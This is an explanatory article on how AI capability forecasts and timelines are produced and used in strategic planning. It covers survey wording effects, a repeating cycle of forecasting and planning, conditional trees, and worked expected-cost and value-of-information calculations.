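# Using AI capability forecasts in strategic planning, and revising the forecasts from what planning teaches

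## What AI capability forecasts are and what planners need from them

An AI capability forecast is a statement, usually with probabilities, of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date. AI developers rely on these forecasts when they order computing equipment, funders when they choose which research to support, and governments when they write laws or set up agencies. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human work at least as well as people do. Definitions of AGI vary in important ways.

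Planners need forecasts because many useful things take years to prepare. Suppose a government agency must decide in December 2026 whether to build a secure laboratory for testing AI systems that could help someone design a weapon. Construction and hiring take three years, so the laboratory would open at the end of 2029. If the dangerous systems appear in 2028, the laboratory will open too late. If they appear in 2045, the agency will have paid for fifteen years of guards and ageing equipment. The three years are the project's lead time, the time between deciding on an action and the action taking effect. Because of this lead time, the agency most wants to know how likely such systems are to appear before the end of 2029, and how likely they are not to appear until long after that.

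### Where forecasts come from

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster takes a quantity with a long record and extends the line. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe a famous success, a 1995 textbook that plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a machine would pass the best human in 1997. The best-known trend in AI today is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An extrapolation yields a date when the line crosses some level, perhaps with a range around it. It does not show that the trend tracks what the planner cares about. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts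 in AI are Wrong*, argues that it often doesn't: the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, another leading developer, so the size of the gap across the industry is uncertain.

Expert surveys collect judgements instead of measurements. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves to get a spread of dates for the whole group. The respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of them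 gave probabilities for fixed years, and half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task within 34 years, and the second group gave even odds within 17. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so the team weighted them equally.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. In a forecasting tournament, entrants state probabilities and the organisers score them afterwards. Both produce probabilities that move with the news. AI systems now compete in them, and took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the questions in that contest closed within months. A market on an event decades away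 ties up traders' money for that long, and a question about when "AGI" will arrive needs a test that settles whether it has. The test is usually narrower than the idea, which probably makes the forecast date earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Skill at short-range questions also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts of AI progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over the eighteen months to October 2026 nearly everyone expected slower AI progress than occurred, and that expert generalist forecasters ("superforecasters") missed by more than AI experts did.

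Some forecasting models are based on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The forecaster estimates how much compute a given ability would require, then projects when developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model based its estimate on the computation a human brain performs and put the median arrival of AGI around 2050; later updates moved it earlier. Estimates of brain computation differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to such inputs can shift the result by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, instead used METR's time horizons to estimate the compute required for an Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which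 time horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one does. A compute model gives planners a full range of dates and a list of assumptions to challenge, and the assumptions may be more useful to them than the dates.

A scenario is a described course of events that people use to test plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class scenarios separately from both statistical and judgmental forecasting. The most widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, traces a path from the AI of that year to systems that automate AI research. A scenario can expose a missing step in a plan, such as an official who needs information but has no legal right to it. It need not include a probability, and readers tend to supply their own. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that many news outlets reported *AI 2027*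 as a sharp prediction, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors had meant it as an illustrative early case.

### Why a single date cannot settle a plan

A probability distribution over dates divides 100% probability among the years in which an event might happen and the possibility that it never does. A percentile is the date by which a given share of that probability has accumulated. If a forecaster gives the event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2029, then 2029 is the 20th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

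Here are two invented forecasts for the systems that the agency's laboratory would test.

| Chance that the systems exist by the end of | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 1% | 15% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Broad forecast | 20% | 37% | 50% | 63% | 85% |

Both forecasts have a median of 2035, but an official needs more than the median because the two support different plans. Under the narrow forecast, the agency can be nearly certain that a laboratory begun now will open in time, and it could delay the decision for a year with little risk. The broad forecast leaves a one-in-five chance that the laboratory opens too late even if work starts now, which is a reason to arrange some temporary testing capacity as well. It also leaves a 15% chance that the building will still have no use in 2060, which is a reason to make it convertible.

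Real forecasts of advanced AI look much more like the broad one. Ord discusses Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to after 2050. Split by US presidential term, the distribution gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, so these numbers are out of date, but they still show how broad a forecast can be. Ord's own distribution is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

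A median forecast can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under this assumption gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, since the two medians may come from different people. Still, a plan that treats 2050 as the even-odds year uses a date several years earlier than the forecast implies.

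### Capability, deployment and societal change

A planner also needs to know which event a forecast date refers to. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that discussions of AGI often conflate. A capability exists when some system first has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use that capability in widely available products and ordinary work. Societal change begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

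How long the gaps last is disputed. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, because owners had to rebuild their plants around the new motors. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might even speed up its own adoption. The electrical precedent shows that a long delay is possible, but it probably shows little else.

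Forecasts of job losses may conflict because the forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap*, by Anthropic's economists Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), compared US adults with the company's own staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four-fifths or more of what they now do at work. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups differ mainly over what AI will be able to do. Other people accept early dates for capability but disagree about how quickly the later steps toward job losses will follow. A planner with two conflicting forecasts of job losses should therefore find out which step the forecasters disagree about.

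Each of these dates suits a different decision. The testing laboratory has to be ready when the capability exists, even if only one company has it, because a dangerous system can do harm long before the public can buy it. A retraining programme for office workers can follow deployment and early signs in the labour market, which leaves more time. A fourth date is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how events turn out. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the time until this point among the things people mean by a timeline. For someone trying to prevent a loss of control, it would be the real deadline, and it could fall before any visible effect on the economy.

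### How far the definition moves the date

The starkest example is in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another question asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

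The survey team could not explain the gap. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption, so the gap should not reflect a difference between capability and deployment unless some respondents ignored the instruction. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment. The occupations question also followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. In addition, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, a planner who took either date at face value would be relying partly on how the question happened to be worded.

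Newer estimates have changed, but not all in the same way. The next round of the same survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, came out only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports its results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, gives timelines at the short end of the range.

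| Forecasting target | Estimate | Source and date of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 |
| The same | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio, December 2024 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 |
| The same | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio, December 2024 |
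| AI beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 |
| AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |

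Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. The last target in the table is, if anything, harder than the one above it, yet its forecasters expect it decades sooner. Part of the difference is due to timing. The AI Futures Project revised its dates after METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, whereas the expert panel had answered months earlier. Part of the difference is a real disagreement about the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this is evidence that AI will soon master everything else, because progress in other fields may have to wait for new data to be collected. That objection applies to the 2027 dates for all expert work, but much less to the AI Futures Project's nearer forecast that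 AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Without a definition, nobody can score the prediction cleanly, and planners can't tell how to prepare for it.

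### What a decision needs besides a forecast

Even a precise forecast that represents its uncertainty accurately doesn't settle most of a decision. Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers also consider their objectives, options, constraints (money, law, politics) and tolerance for risk. They suggest that one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts is that knowing an event has a 20% chance is of limited help to someone who wants to know whether a particular action would change that chance.

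To decide whether to act, a planner needs a conditional forecast, which predicts what happens if a stated action or policy is taken. An agency considering whether to build a laboratory might ask for the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack by 2032 if it builds the laboratory, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between these forecasts may not measure the effect of the agency's choice, which is what it needs to know. Governments are more likely to build laboratories when they are already worried, so a forecaster could correctly give a higher chance of attack if the laboratory is built, even though the laboratory itself makes attacks less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting. It also reports that AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, did significantly worse on conditional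 ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

Two planners can both believe the broad forecast from the table of invented numbers, with its 20% by the end of 2029, and sensibly make different choices. A security agency that wants to prevent a single disastrous attack builds a laboratory at once, because no other body can do the testing. Its budget runs for several years, and it accepts that the laboratory may stand idle for a long time. A university research fund that wants to advance the science of AI testing over decades waits, because it can rent space in someone else's laboratory at six months' notice. Its money comes one year at a time, and it would lose some publications by starting late. If the fund could no longer rent space, it might have reason to build as well, even if the forecast stayed the same.

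## How a repeating cycle of forecasting and planning was designed

Forecasts that aren't tailored to a decision often miss the question a planner has to answer. One remedy is to forecast repeatedly and use each round to choose better questions for the next. Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn University, designed such a process for transformative AI, meaning any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or people's quality of life. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), he considered forecasts consisting only of timelines undesirable. A planner can't tell from a date which technologies will come first, what they depend on, or how governments and companies might react along the way.

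In the proposed cycle, forecasters collect several kinds of evidence and combine them into a map of future technologies, with a range of dates for each. They give the map to planners and use it to prepare the next round of forecasting.

### Collecting the evidence

The forecasters use several methods because each one fails in some cases. Trend extrapolation doesn't work for a technology that nobody has built, because there is no trend to extend. Superforecasters do well on near-term events, but according to Gruetzemacher they do no better than a coin toss on events more than five years away.

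Four inputs are more or less essential. Indicators are measurable quantities with a history, such as training compute. Tech mining means searching patents and scientific papers by computer for signs of where research is heading. Surveys collect many opinions cheaply, and interviews let forecasters ask experts why they hold their opinions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had already run a suitable survey at three AI conferences in 2018, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). It covered five scenarios of transformative AI and included calibration questions, which check how well a respondent's stated probabilities match how often events happen. Forecasters can give more weight to respondents who do well on these questions.

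Prediction markets, superforecasters and Delphi rounds are optional. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers circulate a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. The forecasters also need draft scenarios to show the experts, which can come from the previous round, interviews or a workshop.

The interviews also test extrapolated trends. An interviewer might show an expert a chart that extends a trend and ask whether the extension is reasonable. An expert who disagrees explains what the trend should look like and what might change it. In 2019, compute was an obvious trend to ask about. One widely cited trend showed the compute used for landmark AI systems doubling every 3.5 months, and critics argued that developers could not afford to continue at that rate for long.

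### Turning the evidence into a map

The central step is judgmental distillation mapping. The forecasters condense the evidence, write questions for each expert, and work through rounds of questionnaires and interviews until they have a directed graph, in which points represent technologies and arrows run from each technology to those it helps bring about. A number on each arrow gives the strength of the influence. A map would typically have between six and twenty technologies.

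Experts or markets can forecast some of these technologies directly, because they are fairly near and easy to define. For each technology too remote to forecast this way, the forecasters ask which earlier technologies it depends on and then calculate its date by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random dates for the earlier technologies thousands of times and works out when the later one would arrive in each case.

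In an invented example, a health ministry wants to know when robots will be able to look after frail people at home. Experts say that a care robot (technology C) requires robot hands as deft as a person's (A) and software that can work in a home unsupervised (B), followed by two years of engineering. They think A is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and B at any time from the start of 2028 to the start of 2034.

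The computer draws a date for A and a date for B, then adds two years to the later one to get a date for C. If it draws early 2028 for A and early 2032 for B, C arrives in early 2034. After ten thousand draws, the forecasters sort the results and take the median.

This case is simple enough to solve by hand. By the start of 2031, A is certain to have arrived, and three of the six years in which B could arrive have passed. The chance that both exist is therefore 1 × 3/6, or 50%, and adding two years gives a median of the start of 2033 for C. By the start of 2030, the chance that both exist is 3/4 × 2/6, so C has a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2032. The middle 80% range for C runs from early 2031 to spring 2035.

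Adding two years to the later of the two medians, 2031, is a quicker way to reach 2033, but it works here only because A is certain to arrive by B's median date. If A had the same range as B, 2028 to 2034, and the two were independent, the chance that both had arrived by their shared median of 2031 would be only 25%, and the median for C would move to early 2034. If a single breakthrough would produce both at once, the median for C would go back to 2033. The experts' opinions about how technologies are connected can therefore affect the forecast as much as their opinions about dates.

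Gruetzemacher published a sample map with randomly chosen input dates, only as an illustration. In it, more than one combination of technologies could lead to general intelligence. Where either of two routes would be enough, the calculation uses the earlier date in each draw.

### Planning with the map and preparing the next round

The map leaves out politics, economics and social reactions, so the planners add these with scenarios. Gruetzemacher recommends two types. The first is a set of three or four broad stories, the kind that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell popularised in the 1970s. These suit officials who know little about AI, and an institution can publish them. The second is a scenario network, in which a workshop produces several hundred possible developments, keeps 30 to 50 plausible ones and links them into paths. That much detail may include sensitive information, so an institution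 might keep the network private. Planners can also play through the scenarios in a role-playing game to train themselves and improve the scenarios.

Meanwhile, the forecasters combine what the experts told them during the mapping with updated indicators, choose new forecasting targets (the precisely defined events or quantities to be forecast), and start another round, perhaps a year after the last.

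The care-robot example shows what a planner could contribute at this point. The ministry is considering whether to license monitoring centres, where one operator watches many robots and takes control when something goes wrong. Its planners ask whether "unsupervised" in the definition of B rules out such an operator. The forecasters check with the experts and discover that they had understood the word differently. Those who gave early dates had allowed for a remote operator, and those who gave late dates had not. For the next round the forecasters replace B with two targets:

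- **B1:** a robot works in a home for a week, and a remote operator takes control no more than once a day.
- **B2:** a robot works in a home for a month, and nobody takes control at all.

The experts now spread their probability for B1 evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2030, and for B2 from the start of 2030 to the start of 2034. With everything else unchanged, the median date for a care robot with a remote operator is mid-2031, and without one it is 2034. The old date of 2033 was almost a year and a half too late for the licensing decision and a year too early for any plan that depended on robots working alone. The new targets are better because an observer can tell whether each has happened, and because each matters to a different decision.

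The forecasters in this example learned from use. Someone tried to act on the forecast and found that it didn't answer the question, though no forecast had failed. The forecasters would learn from outcomes if, say, 2031 passed without the robot hands they had considered certain by then.

The published design does more to support learning from outcomes than from planning. Each new round uses updated indicators and the explanations that experts gave during the mapping. But the paper describes no way for planners to send questions back, so the ministry's question would reach the forecasters only if somebody passed it on. AI experts also don't need to attend the planning exercises, which saves them time but means that the people who know most about the map may never hear where planners got stuck.

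### Rewarding the whole cycle of inquiry

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments made superforecasters famous, had proposed a different kind of cycle two years earlier. An ordinary tournament rewards accurate answers to whatever the organisers ask, even if the questions are trivial. Tetlock wanted tournaments to cover the full cycle of inquiry by also rewarding good questions and useful explanations. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, did not fund his 2017 grant application. Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify his proposal as the only other design that met their criteria for a holistic forecasting framework.

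Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, developed the approach for threats to human survival. Because the most important forecasts in this area take decades to check, and those that can be checked quickly may not matter, they propose having two separate teams of proven forecasters predict the median of each other's answers. The teams get feedback within days, even on a question about 2050 or a matter of opinion, such as which question most deserves asking. Karger and his colleagues acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a mistake.

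To reward good questions, they ask teams to build conditional trees. These are branching diagrams that begin with an event a few years away and show how its outcome would change the forecast for a later one. Call the early event A and the later event X. The value of asking about A is its evidence ratio:

|average P(X if A) − average P(X if not A)| ÷ (ε + average disagreement)

P is the probability that each forecaster gives, and ε (epsilon) is a small constant. The organisers calculate the average disagreement by taking the standard deviation, or spread, of the forecasts on each of the two branches and averaging the results. A question scores well if its answer would change people's forecasts a lot and bring them closer to agreement.

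In one illustrative tree, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. X has a 45% chance if A happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the standard deviation on each branch were 10 percentage points, the ratio would be about 3.5. A second tree replaces the programming test with a baseball team winning the World Series. The chance of rapid growth is 15% on both branches, so the ratio is zero. A high ratio shows only that forecasters believe the early event is informative, and they could be wrong. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, have since tested this way of generating questions by asking experts to build trees about AI risk.

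Teams would also look for early-warning indicators, near-term events that tend to come before the outcome of interest. Karger and colleagues want each indicator to track that outcome closely and overlap as little as possible with the others. Three indicators that always rise and fall together are hardly more useful than one.

A team earns credit for an explanation when it moves other forecasters towards the truth. Suppose a reader raises a forecast from 30% to 50% after reading an explanation. If the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the team gains 0.24. If it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the team loses 0.16. The organisers average these changes over all readers, so a persuasive but wrong explanation lowers the team's score.

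Tetlock and several collaborators have tried a tournament of this type, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They asked specialists and superforecasters to explain their forecasts of threats to humanity, and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, which suggests that better incentives may not settle such disagreements. The result is weaker evidence about planners, who may have less fixed opinions and could learn from an explanation that failed to persuade a forecaster who disagreed.

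In the last stage, teams estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk if it took effect immediately. This wording keeps governments' reasons for adopting a policy from distorting the forecast, but nobody can check the answer against events, since no real policy takes effect that way. Karger and colleagues also calculate that all the stages together could roughly double the benefit of a policy choice, from a 2-point to a 4.3-point cut in a hypothetical 10% risk, but they call the numbers guesswork. A more useful suggestion is a randomised trial that would show different policymakers trees with higher or lower evidence ratios and measure how fast they change their minds. This would test whether forecasts influence the people they are for, which accuracy scores don't measure.

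### What forecasting experts considered important

In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi method to ask what AI forecasting researchers should work on first. They invited 32 experts, and 15 took part: five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. In the first round the experts suggested questions and methods. In the second, 12 of them scored items on the combined list from 1 to 5 for both importance and feasibility, and could skip any item.

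| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers and develop suitable measures | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Methods that combine statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
| Simulation and role-playing games | 2.91 | 4.38 |

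The experts thought that informing decision-makers was almost as important as finding out whether forecasts are any good, but they were less confident that research could achieve it. The feasibility score for informing decision-makers looks low mainly in comparison with its importance score, since the average feasibility score across all the questions was 3.35. Only seven or eight people scored each of the top two questions, so differences of a few tenths mean very little.

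The results were mixed for the 2019 framework. Its basic principle, combining statistics with judgement, got the highest importance score of any method. But that score came from six people, and the study's first author had proposed such a combination the year before. The experts saw role-playing games as easy to run but not very important, and they were lukewarm about two of the optional inputs, markets and tournaments. Self-selection may have affected all these results. Five of the 15 participants worked on forecasting platforms and had never published on the subject, while everyone who declined to take part had published on it.

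Most participants also produced forecasts, and the study provides little evidence about what planners would find useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose a low-effort way to find out. Researchers would show officials and executives a list of past forecasting targets and their outcomes, and ask which ones would have improved their decisions. Even a few structured interviews might reveal targets that nobody could use.

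### Cost, dependence on experts and validation

A full round would be expensive. The forecasters have to write separate questions for each expert, combine the answers and run the workshops, and Gruetzemacher thinks most projects would need a team. He suggests that early-career staff do most of the work, with forecasting specialists as advisers. Each scenario network also requires 15 to 20 experts and, by one rule of thumb, four half-day workshops to build. Companies could ask their own employees to take part and rich nonprofits could pay people, but universities might struggle to recruit enough experts. *Ross Gruetzemacher*, a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives some idea of the effort of reaching experts. He travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for his dissertation.

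The schedule is yearly because of these costs, but that may now be too slow. The AI Futures Project revised its timelines more than once in 2026. A ministry could update its indicators between rounds, but it would still rely on expert opinions up to a year old about the links.

Relying on experts is a weakness of the method as well as an expense. There are few of them, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise inexperienced researchers to practise on doctoral students, because they worry that clumsy surveys will tire the experts out and make them refuse future requests. An organisation that consults only its own staff may get a biased map, and the forecasters who decide what to show each expert have many opportunities to impose their own views. Running more simulations can't correct any of these problems. If the experts in the care-robot example estimate two years of engineering and the real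 figure is four, the median for C should be 2035, but the simulation will still produce 2033 however many draws it makes.

Gruetzemacher proposes to validate the method with a small pilot that includes targets one to three years away. If those forecasts proved accurate, the organisers could justify spending more. The pilot is worth running, but it would test the easiest part of the map. By the experts' figures, the care robot cannot arrive before the start of 2030, so a three-year pilot starting in January 2027 would end before anyone could check the date that the simulation produced. It would check some of the experts' direct forecasts for A and B, which a plain survey could have supplied. Gruetzemacher also suggests trying the method in fields where results arrive sooner, which would do more to test the links.

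If the pilot's forecasts were no more accurate than existing ones, the organisers would also have to consider whether the process had helped with planning. This is sensible because a mediocre forecast can still reveal a gap in a plan. But they would need to decide in advance what counts as help, because otherwise they could call almost any failed forecast a useful exercise.

### How much of the cycle anyone has run

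Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in their 2020 research agenda that neither his framework nor Tetlock's had yet been demonstrated in practice. In his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), Gruetzemacher calls his work the first known study to demonstrate a holistic forecasting framework in any context. The two statements are compatible if "demonstrate" in the dissertation means trying out the components. He used a survey, interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi study, developed and tried two new mapping techniques, and produced forecasts with two of his methods. The abstract mentions no planning exercise and no second round of the cycle.

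There seems to be no published account of a complete cycle since then, although a company or government could have run one privately. Some projects resemble parts of it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels built scenarios of advanced AI with groups of experts and some elements of the Delphi method. CFG intended the scenarios to help governments prepare, not as predictions, and warned that the approach might not be practical for other studies. The book chapter *Artificial Canaries* describes a method for finding early-warning signs of transformative AI applications, but only in theory, in the hope that later researchers will try it.

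Most of the individual techniques have therefore been tried in some form, but there is no recorded trial of using planning to revise the forecasts. An organisation could test that step without running the full process. It could give one map to a group of planners, collect the questions it left unanswered, rewrite the forecasting targets in response, and have a second group judge whether the new targets were more useful than the originals.

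## How to choose a plan when the date is uncertain

Even a good forecast leaves a planner with a range of dates to plan for. The first step is to compare lead time with the forecast, which gives the chance that preparations will finish too late.

Suppose a government began a three-year programme in August 2026 to train inspectors to check the code that AI systems write inside the leading AI companies. The inspectors would be ready in August 2029. The government wants them in place before the Automated Coder arrives, meaning an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers. Also in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published three personal forecasts of when the Automated Coder will arrive, each combining extrapolated trends with the forecaster's own judgement.

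| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance that the inspectors are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 50–90% |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 50–90% |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 10–50% |

August 2029 falls between Kokotajlo's median and his 90th percentile, so on his forecast the chance of being late is between 50% and 90%. It falls between Lifland's 10th percentile and median, so on that forecast the chance is between 10% and 50%. Drawing a straight line between the known points gives roughly 80% for Kokotajlo and 45% for Lifland, though the real curves are unlikely to be straight.

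All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A government that expects some deliberate slowdown has to adjust them. If it sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the Automated Coder past August 2029, Kokotajlo's 80% becomes 60%.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, but their 10th percentiles are only five months apart. A government that will accept no more than a 10% chance of being late would need its inspectors by January 2027 on Kokotajlo's forecast and by June 2027 on Lifland's. The three-year programme misses both dates, so the government needs a quicker option whichever forecaster is right. A one-year course for experienced programmers would finish in August 2027, when the chance of being late is about 40% on Kokotajlo's forecast and a little over 10% on Lifland's. Cutting two years from the programme helps at least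 as much as learning that Lifland's forecast was the better one.

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that even AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. Lifland's earlier median for such AI was about 2030, as thezvi reports. It would normally come after the Automated Coder, so the inspectors would now probably be late on Lifland's forecast too.

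### Expected cost and regret

Even when AI will probably arrive late, a planner needs to know what each possible mistake would cost before deciding whether to prepare now. For example, a hypothetical agency might give early arrival a probability of 0.3. Preparing now would cost it 10 million. If AI arrives early and the agency is unprepared, it would lose 50 million. If AI arrives late, it would lose nothing by waiting, because it would have time to prepare out of its ordinary budget.

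| Choice | Cost if AI arrives early | Cost if AI arrives late | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 50 | 0 | 15 | 40 |

The expected cost of a choice is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 0, or 15. Regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost, given what happened. If the agency waits and AI arrives early, it pays 50 when it could have paid 10, a regret of 40. If it prepares and AI arrives late, it pays 10 when it could have paid nothing, a regret of 10.

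Preparing is better on both measures, but the two rules can lead to different choices. Preparing has the lower expected cost only if the chance of early arrival is above 20%, since 0.2 × 50 equals the cost of preparing. The agency therefore needs to know only whether the chance is above 20%, not its exact value. A rule that minimises the largest regret doesn't use the probability. If the chance of early arrival were 1%, waiting would have an expected cost of only 0.5, but under the regret rule the agency would still spend 10. The regret rule is hard to defend unless the agency has no idea how likely early arrival is.

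The table also assumes that the preparations are finished in time. Suppose they have only an even chance of being ready if AI arrives early. The expected cost of preparing is then 10 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 50, or 17.5, and waiting has the lower expected cost. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of being ready for an early arrival is at least two-thirds. News that AI is coming sooner can therefore weaken the case for a slow project, which is less likely to be finished in time, even though it strengthens the case for a fast one.

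### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information is how much a forecast is expected to improve the outcome of a decision. Without a further forecast, the agency prepares and pays 10. With a perfect forecast, it would prepare only if AI was going to arrive early, which has a 30% chance, so its expected cost would be 0.3 × 10, or 3. A perfect forecast is worth the difference, 7, and the agency should never pay more than that for any forecast.

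Real forecasts make mistakes. Suppose a signal is right 80% of the time, whether AI is going to arrive early or late.

- It points to early arrival in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, of cases. The chance of early arrival is then 0.24 ÷ 0.38, about 63%, and the agency prepares at a cost of 10.
- It points to late arrival in the other 62%. The chance of early arrival is then 0.06 ÷ 0.62, just under 10%. The agency waits, at an expected cost of about 4.8.

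The average over both cases is 6.8, so the signal is worth 10 − 6.8 = 3.2, less than half as much as a perfect forecast.

A signal that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here. When it points to late arrival, the chance of early arrival falls from 30% to 22%, which is still above the 20% threshold below which the agency would choose not to prepare. The agency would prepare whatever the signal, so it shouldn't pay for it. The signal would have to be right more than about 63% of the time to have any value in this decision.

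Higher stakes can also make a forecast worthless. If being unprepared cost 500 instead of 50, the agency would prepare whenever the chance of early arrival was above 2%. The signal that is right 80% of the time never lowers that chance below about 10%, so the agency would prepare whatever the signal showed. A moderately good forecast may therefore change nothing when the stakes are enormous, which is often when people most want one.

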